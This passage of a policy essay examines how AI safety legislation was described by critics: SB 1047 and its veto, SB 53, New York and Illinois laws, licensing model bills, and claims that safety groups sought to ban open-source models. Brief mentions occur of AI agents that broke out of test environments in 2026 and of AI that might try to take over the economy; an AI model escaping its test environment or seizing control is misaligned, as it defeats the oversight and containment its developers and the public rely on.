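The committee's staff felt they had to deny in writing that the bill banned the creation and use of AI above a compute threshold. They were right, because crossing the threshold only made a developer subject to the bill's duties. But the bill did prohibit releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let the attorney general ask a court to order the deletion of a model's weights. An opponent could honestly have called this a conditional ban on releasing dangerous models.

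### The claims against it

Many opponents made other claims. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings that is fairly sympathetic to the bill, lists four claims as significant misrepresentations.

Critics said that developers would have to prove or guarantee that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Caltech researchers called this "virtually impossible" in a letter. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance", which under its text did not mean full or practical certainty. The critics had some grounds for objecting, because reasonable assurance was probably stricter than "reasonable care", the centuries-old standard of negligence law that replaced it in August. According to Brookings, the misrepresentation likely helped bring about that change.

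The claim that developers could go to prison was worse. Developers would have submitted their safety documents under penalty of perjury, and the start-up incubator Y Combinator promoted the idea that they could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". One critic warned of officials with police powers who could jail people "for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research", which resembles the mathematics slogan. In California, perjury requires a person to state something they know to be false, so an honest mistake would not have been perjury. Some people worried, more reasonably, about an ambitious prosecutor. The legislature replaced perjury with ordinary civil liability.

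The critics had a better case on the shutdown requirement. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, said the requirement would kill open-source AI because developers cannot switch off a model that other people have downloaded. An amendment of 20 June had limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, but another clause still referred to "a covered model" without that limit. The final version fixed the wording.

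The most common claim was that the bill would burden start-ups and academics. Li said it would harm "budding coders", and Andreessen Horowitz said it applied to fine-tuning whatever the cost. Both were wrong about the bill as it then stood. But the objection had more basis in early 2024, before the bill included the $100 million condition. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* shows that the definition then covered models that met the threshold of 10^26 operations and also models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one of that size. As methods improved, a much cheaper model might have met that second test. Brookings also identifies a flaw in the May version: a company could alter someone else's model indefinitely while the original developer stayed liable.

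Several other criticisms were accurate, or at least fair. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and many trade associations opposed the bill because it regulated how developers build models rather than the harm caused by using them, which was an accurate description of the bill. OpenAI added that national security risks were a matter for the federal government. Fortune (2024) noted in July that some of these companies' leaders had earlier asked for regulation, and a critic could reply that they were more willing to support regulation in general than a specific bill.

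Predictions of economic ruin are harder to assess because the bill never took effect. Local News Matters quoted a letter from Y Combinator and more than 130 founders saying that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". In September 2026, with the milder SB 53 in force, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) stated that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies were in the state. That figure is the state's own boast, and it can't show what SB 1047 would have done because SB 53 requires so much less.

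### The veto

The Senate had passed an early version by 32 votes to 1. Opposition grew over the summer, and the August amendments weakened the bill considerably. The biggest concession, requested by Anthropic, a company that develops frontier models, prevented the attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices unless a critical harm had happened or was imminent. Both houses then passed the final bill by roughly three to one.

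Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

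These are the objections about weak proxies and about use. They do not include the slogan, and Newsom's first argument conflicts with it, because that argument supports a law that covers more models. But he had heard months of lobbying, and a veto message is written for the public, so his stated reasons may not be why he vetoed the bill.

### What became law

Newsom appointed a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) describes the approach the group outlined, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government gets the power to check.

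Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener had also written. It uses the same 10^26 compute threshold as the vetoed bill. Developers above the threshold that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. All developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an authority such as the police if lives are in imminent danger.

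SB 53 does not forbid releasing a model or require a shutdown switch. The bill started out much narrower than SB 1047, but its sponsors still made concessions to opponents, including dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The largest fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to all the bill's duties. Under SB 1047's formula, a first violation involving a $100 million model could have cost $10 million. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

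New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and the governor negotiated them down to $1 million before signing. The act takes effect in January 2027. It also uses the 10^26 threshold and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that developers must disclose incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, has similar requirements and restores the audit requirement that California dropped. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

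By October 2026 even AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, accepted mandatory transparency. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### What happened to the slogan

The people who used the slogan got what they wanted in Washington when Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, as he had promised. The mathematics argument probably had little to do with it. Andreessen said the "final straw" in his break with Biden was a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains. *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025) introduced a discussion in which his firm's partners celebrated the move from "pause AI" to "win the AI race" and named China's rapid progress as one of the causes.

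Some people who used the slogan may not have held the principle firmly. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on two new Anthropic models, and the company shut off access to them. Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, complained that investors who had accused Biden of wanting to do this were now cheering. Masnick's site, Techdirt, doesn't reliably support AI regulation itself. Its article *SB 1047* called the bill of that name ill-conceived and urged a veto.

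Since then the argument has mostly moved to where to set the threshold. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Sacks objected to the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations, which he said would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". But he also said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That implies he did not consider every such threshold a ban on mathematics.

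Sacks has a better case than those who made the same complaint about SB 1047. He put leading models at around 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Llama 3.1 405B crossed 10^25 in 2024. At the chip prices in the earlier illustration, a 10^25-operation training run costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A minimum revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 would answer most of his objection.

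Other opponents now attack bills that define banned AI by its abilities. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that Senator Sanders's bill would ban. This is again a complaint about scope, and a strong one if the bill's definitions are as loose as the magazine says.

California has since returned to ideas that Newsom rejected. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of companies' test environments, he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived the "kill switch" from SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. The resulting recommendations, published in November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California,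 2026), include mandatory standards, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature from January to implement them, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A cap on recursive self-improvement would directly restrict a line of research, so it is closer to what Andreessen warned about than anything in SB 1047.

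## What would the bills with licences, emergency powers and criminal penalties have done?

Under SB 1047, a company that had written its safety protocol could have started training without anyone's permission. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group, wanted companies to get permission first. In April 2024 it published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a complete model bill that any member of Congress could have introduced. The Center's *Release* (2024) lists a new federal agency, permits, monitoring of AI chips, civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the bill clause by clause in *RTFB*. He shares the Center's worry about AI risk and supported most of the bill's core ideas, but he wanted some provisions changed or deleted.

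### Who would have needed permission

The President would have appointed the head of the agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with the Senate's consent. The agency's senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years. The bill sorted AI systems into four tiers.

| Tier | Which systems | What the developer had to do |
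|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Initially, those trained with less than 10^24 FLOP | Nothing |
| Medium concern | Initially, those trained with 10^24 FLOP or more and not in a higher tier | Register the training plan and test every month |
| High concern | Those with a capability that could pose major security risks, or at or near the frontier | Obtain permits |
| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | Meet deployment rules due within 30 months |

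A developer in the medium tier would have had to stop training if its system scored 80% on any of the benchmarks that marked the next tier. Many start-ups could afford to reach the medium tier's threshold of 10^24 operations, since a run of that size costs about $1.4 million at the $2-an-hour chip price used earlier to illustrate SB 1047.

The high tier would have included every leading model, whether or not anyone had found a dangerous capability in it. The developer of such a model would have needed separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights and deployment, and would have had to apply again after any substantial change. Three officials picked at random would have decided each application within 60 days. A company could have appealed to a board and then to the courts. Makers of systems for specialised tasks, such as weather forecasting or fraud detection,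 could have used a form of less than two pages.

The officials would score each application. For a training permit, they would consider how well the developer could predict the system's capabilities and whether it planned to halt if the predictions failed. For a deployment permit, they would look for evidence that the system would behave as intended and that the developer could shut it down. Shutting a system down is close to impossible once its weights are openly released. The agency would decide later how much each factor counted.

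### Crimes and emergencies

According to Mowshowitz, some violations were felonies carrying 10 to 25 years in prison. They included defying an emergency order, training a model after the agency had refused a permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions and knowingly lying in an application. Misdemeanours, carrying six months to a year, included using or improving a frontier model without a permit and recklessly failing to meet the requirements. Deliberately lowering a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny was also a misdemeanour, though Mowshowitz thought it was at least as bad as lying.

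The penalties gave developers an odd incentive not to apply for a licence. A developer who trained without applying risked a year in prison, while one who trained after being refused risked at least ten. But most of the felonies required proof that the person acted knowingly, so a researcher who made an honest mistake had little reason to fear a long sentence.

The civil rules were harsher on careful companies. Developers would have been strictly liable, meaning they would have had to pay for harm even if they had not been negligent, with an exception for some good-faith errors. Both the government and private parties could have sued, and developers could not have argued in their defence that nobody could have foreseen the model's behaviour.

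The President could have declared an emergency for up to a year over an AI-related risk to national security, and only Congress could have extended it. During the emergency, the government could have suspended permits, seized model weights, limited access to hardware or imposed a general moratorium. It could also have taken any other lawful action that the agency's head thought necessary against an imminent major security risk. The President alone could therefore have started a year-long national halt, roughly the domestic part of what Yudkowsky had demanded in Time.

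### What the critics quoted

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts rarely allow one. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study with a co-author from MIRI, accepts part of this objection from the advocates' side. It argues that restricting the release of open models would be a prior restraint, and that classifying AI research would be a classic one. But it also argues that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights. Duffield's objection is therefore serious, but the law is less certain than "abjectly" implies.

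Matt Mittelsteadt objected to the severability clause, which tells courts what to keep if they strike down part of a law. He said the clause came close to declaring AI too scary for the Constitution to apply. That paraphrase was wrong on the main point, because the clause asked courts to amend any unconstitutional part so that it reduced risk "to the maximum extent permitted by the Constitution". The request was still strange, since American courts generally decline to rewrite statutes. Even Mowshowitz, who liked the clause, doubted that the legal system allows this by default.

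Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had ever read and a jobs programme for "doomers who want to regulate math". But he quoted the text he objected to, and part of it was hard to defend. When Congress strikes down an agency's rule, the agency may not issue another that is substantially the same. Under the bill, changing one threshold or penalty by 20% would have made a rule different enough. If Congress had struck down a rule that applied above 10^24 operations, the agency could have replaced it with a stricter one that applied above 8 × 10^23.

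Mowshowitz wanted this provision removed and conceded that Chilson had a strong point. He was less troubled by a clause that let urgent rules take effect without the usual 60-day wait, because Congress could still strike them down later. Courts, however, could not have weakened a stricter definition without clear and convincing evidence that doing so posed no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. Chilson exaggerated when he said the section tried to get around any check from Congress or the courts, but the checks would have been much weaker than usual.

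Mowshowitz himself made the best case that officials would have had arbitrary power. They could have considered an applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation", so a company could have met every written requirement and still been refused a permit. He thought the government might turn away Elon Musk, or newcomers in general. Large companies would probably have done better because they have more resources and longer records. Some of the triggers for needing a permit were also vague. For example, a developer would have needed a new training permit to add "features", and Mowshowitz couldn't tell what counted as one.

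He still thought officials needed some discretion. He argued that companies would find ways around any fixed list of requirements, so rules that worked without human judgment would have to be much more restrictive. This is a fair reply to people who want simple rules, but less persuasive to those who distrust whoever will run the agency in ten years.

### The 2025 version

The Center published a revised bill, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2025. The Center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, described the bill as more "Republican-friendly", with more work for private auditors and less for bureaucrats. A developer would hire an independent auditor to certify that its safeguards could prevent a catastrophe. A new federal office would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit, according to the Center for AI Policy (2025).

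The new bill exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training, which answered most complaints about its effect on start-ups. Private parties could sue only as a group that had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage. Wholesalers would have to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. The emergency powers now came with compensation for innocent parties. In its announcement, the Center mentioned liability reform but not criminal penalties, which it had advertised a year earlier.

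Under the revision, the government would still have decided whether a company could release a frontier model, which was the feature libertarian critics disliked most. Green-Lowe argued that current law let companies release, without any testing, an AI that might try to take over the world's economy. He also defended the emergency powers as a limit on the government. Without a plan written in advance, he said, officials might hesitate too long or overreact, for example by nationalising all advanced AI over a marginal threat.

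### Gladstone's plan, MIRI's treaty and a lawsuit

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill closely resembled part of a report that the US State Department commissioned from the consultancy Gladstone AI in November 2022, under a contract that TIME put at $250,000. The report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), was ready in February 2024. It proposed criminal and civil liability, emergency powers, and a licensing agency with almost the same name as the one in the Center's bill. The Center acknowledged in *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) that its bill corresponded to this part of the report, though it did not endorse every suggestion.

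Gladstone's plan also went beyond the bill. It called for interim safeguards before Congress acted, export controls on the AI supply chain and, eventually, an international agency to check that countries complied. TIME reported that the plan urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of the weights of powerful models, possibly with jail time for violations.

The report was easy to misread as government policy. TIME's headline correctly called it "Government-Commissioned", but the report's first page states that its views are not the government's. The article, as quoted by OODA Loop, said that Congress should make it illegal to train models above a certain level of computing power. It said the new agency would set that level, and that the report gave one just above GPT-4's as an example. Some readers still took the numbers as recommendations. In a reply to *On the Gladstone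 Report*, Gladstone insisted that they were only illustrations and that TIME had got this right.

MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, leaves much less for a future agency to decide. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. This would rule out repeating the training of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 model, which took about 40 times the permitted computation. The Center's 2024 bill also set a threshold of 10^24, but required only registration and monthly tests above it. Under the treaty, owners of more than about 16 leading AI chips would also have to move them into monitored facilities, and governments would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer.

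In November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking a maximalist remedy, a halt to further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

### What did the Center's bills achieve?

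No member of Congress seems to have introduced either version. Green-Lowe mentioned no sponsor when he listed the Center's accomplishments in a 2025 appeal for donations, and he surely would have if there had been one. He did report 406 meetings with congressional offices, and said three offices had accepted the Center's edits to their own bills. One edit gave a safety office more power, and another protected officials' financial independence. He kept the offices' names private, so outsiders can't check this. None of the three bills passed.

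Green-Lowe's account also gives some evidence of how drastic a proposal can be before officials stop listening. When the Center's staff raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, they got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended, but people invited them back when they talked about mandatory audits. He had a strategy to defend, but he was also admitting that the Center had failed to interest officials in the policy he thought most effective.

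Within days of the 2024 bill's publication, three commentators guessed at whether it would damage milder ones. Chilson said it should slam the Overton window shut, and another critic, Jeremiah Johnson, said it would only hurt the cause of regulation. Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, hoped it would move the window the other way.

Opponents of SB 1047 did use very similar charges against that much milder bill. From the New World's *Block SB 1047* warned of "unelected bureaucrats" with power over criminal liability and called one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety, an extremist organization. This is weak evidence that the more drastic bill had tainted the milder one, because the essay bases the charge of extremism on the sponsor's belief that AI could cause human extinction. It could have made that charge even if the Center for AI Policy had never existed.

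CSIS found that the most pro-regulatory state bills made little progress, while more modest ones became law. This suggests that heavy regulation is hard to pass, but it doesn't show whether the heavier proposals made the modest ones harder or easier to pass. Nobody seems to have measured that effect for the Center's bills.

The Center started in June 2023 with four volunteers, reached its full staff of ten only in January 2025, and closed later that year because it ran out of money. In *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a former staff member blamed hiring too quickly, internal disagreement about direction, and funders' very high bar for political advocacy. Nobody who discussed the closure with the writer argued that the Center had done more harm than good, but the writer said "we don't really know" whether it had done much good.

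Neither insider says the bill's reception caused the closure. The former staff member says funders worried that advocacy could backfire by making AI a partisan issue or locking in a bad policy. Some funders may have had the 2024 bill in mind, but that is conjecture.

### The order of June 2026

Two years after critics attacked the idea of permits, the Trump administration took a frontier model off the market without any licensing law. On 12 June 2026, it used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its model Fable 5, out of concern about the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the result a de facto licensing regime and noted that commentators with very different views of regulation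 had said the same.

Bullock left open whether the order was wise, because that depended on how serious the model's vulnerability was. Bullock objected to the method, because officials had apparently been caught by surprise and had relied on powers not designed for AI, with no due process for the company. This is close to the overreaction Green-Lowe had warned about.

The administration intervened with more than one model. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI wants legislation, so it has a reason to emphasise how disorderly the process is. But according to Bullock, senior officials had also discussed requiring a licence before release, as with drug approval.

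The Center's 2024 bill would in some ways have treated Anthropic better than the June order did. Anthropic would have received a decision on an ordinary application within 60 days and could have appealed it. The bill's emergency powers could have stopped the model just as abruptly, though with a one-year limit unless Congress agreed to extend it. Mowshowitz had argued in 2024 that the government could already shut down an AI project in an emergency, and that writing the power into law was better than pretending it did not exist. The June order supports his first claim.

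It also supports the critics in one respect, because officials did use broad powers over AI suddenly and without clear standards, as the critics had feared. Someone persuaded by this may want Congress to take powers away from the executive, whereas Bullock wants Congress to write better rules.

The order weakens the argument that licensing is extreme because no American government would do it. A Republican administration that had promised to deregulate AI was soon deciding which models the public could use. Opponents can still fairly call other parts of the 2024 bill extreme because they remain far outside current practice, especially the long prison sentences and the duties that began at about $1.4 million of computing power.

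Some related ideas now have sponsors who are difficult to dismiss as alarmists. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported a 2025 plan to block most state AI laws, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would have the government license private auditors for the largest developers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), an auditor who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary, who could consider an emergency order. The Center had proposed both private audits and emergency powers a year earlier, but there is no evidence that the drafters took them from its bill.

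## Did AI safety groups try to outlaw open-source AI?

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have had officials consider whether a developer could shut its model down, which is impossible once the weights are public. Open-source developers saw requirements like this as effectively bans. In *Keep Open Source Free*, Ng complained of having to persuade governments "not to outlaw, or make impractical" the publication of advanced models.

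In January 2024 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argued that many AI safety groups had proposed bans that would have criminalised publishing existing models, and published a list of those groups. People who ran open models often said that safety groups wanted to ban the models. Others replied that this was a myth because the groups only wanted limits on a few future models, a reply 1a3orn called false.

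The formula given earlier (6 × parameters × training tokens) shows which open models were above the limits that various groups proposed.

| Open model | Released | Estimated FLOP | Above 10^23? | Above 10^24? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 5 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| Falcon 40B | May 2023 | 2 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 8 × 10^22 | No | No | No |
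| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 4 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The documents behind the list

In June 2023 the Center for AI Safety sent proposed rules to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department. As 1a3orn quotes them, the rules would have covered any system that took about 10^23 FLOP to train, had about 80 billion parameters, or scored above 70% on the MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that Hendrycks, the Center's director, had helped create. The Center expected to update the FLOP figure as training became more efficient, which in practice meant lowering it.

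1a3orn concluded that the requirements for such systems would effectively have banned publishing their weights. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #12* supports licences but predicts that open-source developers "would likely be unaffected", because current proposals covered only a handful of systems such as GPT-4. That prediction is hard to reconcile with a threshold of 10^23. The same newsletter links to news about the world's best open-source language model, built in Abu Dhabi, which was evidently Falcon 40B and already over the threshold. The newsletter also suggests that companies might have to secure a frontier model against theft before training it, which is hard to reconcile with publishing its weights. The Center did not explicitly ask for a ban, but 1a3orn was probably right that the requirements would have had that effect.

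The Future Society, a think tank trying to shape the European Union's AI Act, published *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* in 2023. The paper sorts AI into three tiers and places the full set of duties on "Type-II" models, which about ten companies then provided. According to 1a3orn, this tier began at 10^23 FLOP or 68% on the MMLU, and providers had to monitor their models continuously and be able to withdraw them after deployment. Llama 2 70B met both tests, and Meta could not have withdrawn a file that thousands of people had downloaded. So this proposal too would have made open release impossible in practice without forbidding it. 1a3orn's account of the tier may not be exact, though, because it gives an upper limit of 10^26 FLOP, while the paper describes Type-II as the cutting edge and has no tier above it. The paper also mentions separate measures for open source, which might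 have softened the duties.

Jeffrey Ladish, who heads the non-profit Palisade Research, wrote "We can prevent the release of a LLaMA 2!" and called for government action as soon as possible. He thought the model was more likely to cause over a billion dollars of damage than under a million. This was a call to ban one model, but it was one person's appeal rather than a draft law, and Ladish's wording suggests that Meta had not yet released the model.

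Other proposals limited training, whether or not the developer meant to publish the resulting model. *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, from the newsletter Transformer, describes the campaign group ControlAI as an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture. ControlAI and Conjecture were behind *Taking control* (2023), which proposes a worldwide moratorium on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Training Llama 2 70B took about a sixth less compute than that limit, while Falcon 180B, released the month before the proposal, took almost four times the limit. But the moratorium would have restricted OpenAI at least as much as any open-source developer, so it is poor evidence of hostility to open source in particular.

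1a3orn criticised PauseAI for wanting an authority to approve training runs above a size such as 1 billion parameters. The October 2024 version of PauseAI's proposal still includes this demand and does not mention open source (PauseAI, 2024). Even the smallest Llama 2 has 7 billion parameters, so the developers of nearly every popular open language model would have needed approval to train it and to deploy it. An agency could have granted that approval, so this was a licensing system rather than a ban. Above 10^25 FLOP, however, PauseAI would allow training only if someone could guarantee the system's safety, which nobody knew how to do. Llama 3.1 405B, which exceeded that threshold, had by then been public for about three months.

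PauseAI also wants governments to consider limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms, with methods like those used against illegal pornography. An algorithm is mathematics, so the slogan about banning mathematics describes this proposal much more accurately than it described SB 1047.

The list also includes a "StopAI" group, advised by Conjecture, that wanted to end all AI above 10^23 FLOP. The San Francisco protest group Stop AI may be a different organization. In an undated proposal that seems to come from about 2025, the San Francisco group calls on governments to "Ban the open-source proliferation of large AI models", the clearest outright ban in any of these documents. It also wants them to destroy every neural network trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which would include Llama 3.1 405B. It would later lower the limit to 10^12, apparently confusing total operations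 with operations per second. The chip in the earlier cost example would perform 10^12 operations in 2.5 milliseconds, so the limit would cover almost every neural network in use.

1a3orn's main claim therefore holds up, though "criminalised" is too strong for most of the entries. Several groups had proposed rules that would have made it illegal to publish a model like Llama 2 70B, and people who called this a myth were wrong. 1a3orn also named others, including the chief executive of the non-profit SaferAI, who was comfortable with open models only up to about the level of the first LLaMA. 1a3orn proposed calling the groups that wanted such bans the "anti-open source" movement instead of the AI safety movement, and acknowledged that other AI safety groups did not share their aim.

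### SB 1047 and copies that nobody can recall

SB 1047 came much closer to becoming law than anything on the list. It would not have covered any open model in the table, since training even Llama 3.1 405B took less than half of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Open-source developers were worried about the next generation of models, mainly about who would be held responsible for copies that other people had changed.

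The bill called these copies "covered model derivatives". They included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than a set amount of computation. The original developer remained responsible for models fine-tuned below that threshold, but anyone who exceeded it became the new developer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* quotes a passage implying that an early version set the threshold at a quarter of the original training computation. By June 2024 it was 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation needed to make a model subject to the bill.

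The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range. They noted that, according to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI had also reported that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of the training text. A stranger could therefore alter a model at very little cost, while its original developer would still be responsible for it. A company that keeps its weights private has less of this problem, because it can refuse a customer's fine-tuning request or cut the customer off.

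According to Transformer's *Wiener*, the bill's author promised to change the bill so that developers would have to shut down only models in their own possession and would not be liable for a model that someone else had significantly fine-tuned. He kept the promise about shutdowns.

The promise about fine-tuning helped people who modify models more than those who publish them. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no obligations, and that no agency could change this threshold. But a fine-tuner became a developer only after passing both $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations. At $2 an hour for the chip used in the earlier example, that much computation costs about $42 million, so someone could have spent $40 million altering an open model without taking over responsibility for it.

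The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) also kept the rule that mattered most to publishers of weights, a ban on releasing a model if it or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anyone assessing that risk for an open model would have to assume that some users would strip out its safeguards. The clause on fine-tuned copies is confusing because, read literally, it includes only those that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. The drafters presumably did not mean to leave out the cheap modifications that almost everybody makes.

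Critics often left out the rule's limits. The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, and it required reasonable care rather than a guarantee. Still, developers would have found the standard harder to meet for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. Whether that is a flaw depends on how dangerous the model is. If it could help somebody kill thousands of people, being unable to recall it is a good reason to be stricter.

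### What the open-source developers argued

Howard wanted the law to regulate the deployment of models in products or services, not the release of their weights. He thought it should treat a company's internal use of a model the same as use by its customers. His proposal would protect people who publish research, but it does little to stop a criminal who downloads a model and runs it at home, because such a person will ignore any requirement to file a safety assessment.

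His deeper objection, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), was that if only a few companies could use the strongest models, they and anyone willing to steal the weights could become more powerful than any state. Someone who shares the advocates' worry might reply that this is a reason to stop the companies too, roughly as Conjecture and PauseAI proposed. His objection is stronger against SB 1047, which let the companies continue.

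Ng's *Blenders Versus Bombs* compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a kitchen appliance or a guided bomb, and argues that the motor's maker should not be held responsible for the bomb. The comparison works for most uses of AI but is less convincing for the harms in SB 1047. The bill counted only harms that a model had caused or materially enabled, and a model could enable harm by teaching someone how to build a bomb, which a motor cannot do.

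In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng complained that a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could charge fees and change the fine-tuning threshold at will, so small teams without revenue might suddenly need to hire an auditor. The final text met his objection about the threshold by fixing it at $10 million. It also replaced the Division with a nine-member board that had one seat for the open-source community.

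In October 2023 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, organised a statement arguing that public access makes AI safer because more people can examine it. In August 2024 it wrote to California's legislators about SB 1047 with EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts them. They warned that parts of the bill could harm open-source developers. The amendments did not satisfy all such critics. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* calls the revised bill "a kind of purgatory for open models" and complains that the bill's supporters were not candid about where it was heading, though it accepts their claim that the bill was a bare minimum.

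### Were most groups neutral?

Some groups focused on future models. MIRI (2024) told the same US agency that MIRI's answers on open weights were mainly about powerful autonomous systems that people might lose control of. The think tank CFG called for limits only on high-risk models in its recommendations for an AI summit in South Korea, and argued that these limits would not cover most open-source research.

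Later treaty proposals are mixed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which name a threshold. Two would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, far beyond every model in the table. One of these is credited to Miotti, whose 2023 draft treaty in *Taking control* set a much lower limit of 10^24. But MIRI's treaty would still ban training above 10^24 and begin licensing or monitoring at 10^22, which is less compute than the smallest Llama 2 used, so it would not affect "only future models".

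In July 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed a letter supporting open weights. No one admitted to leading the opposition, and some supporters of open weights suspected the AI safety movement. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worries about AI risk himself, thought the suspicion reasonable but mistaken. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten that August, he wrote that most safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral" and that the few whose policies were incompatible with open weights treated this as collateral damage.

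Alexander's account fits 2026 better than 2023, when Ladish was asking the government to block a release. It doesn't fit Stop AI, which lists a ban on open-source release among its demands, although that is a small part of its plan to end all general-purpose AI. Alexander acknowledged that he might have missed some groups. A developer who can no longer publish a model will not care much whether the ban was intended or a side effect, but the difference matters when judging the charge that safety groups set out to destroy open source.

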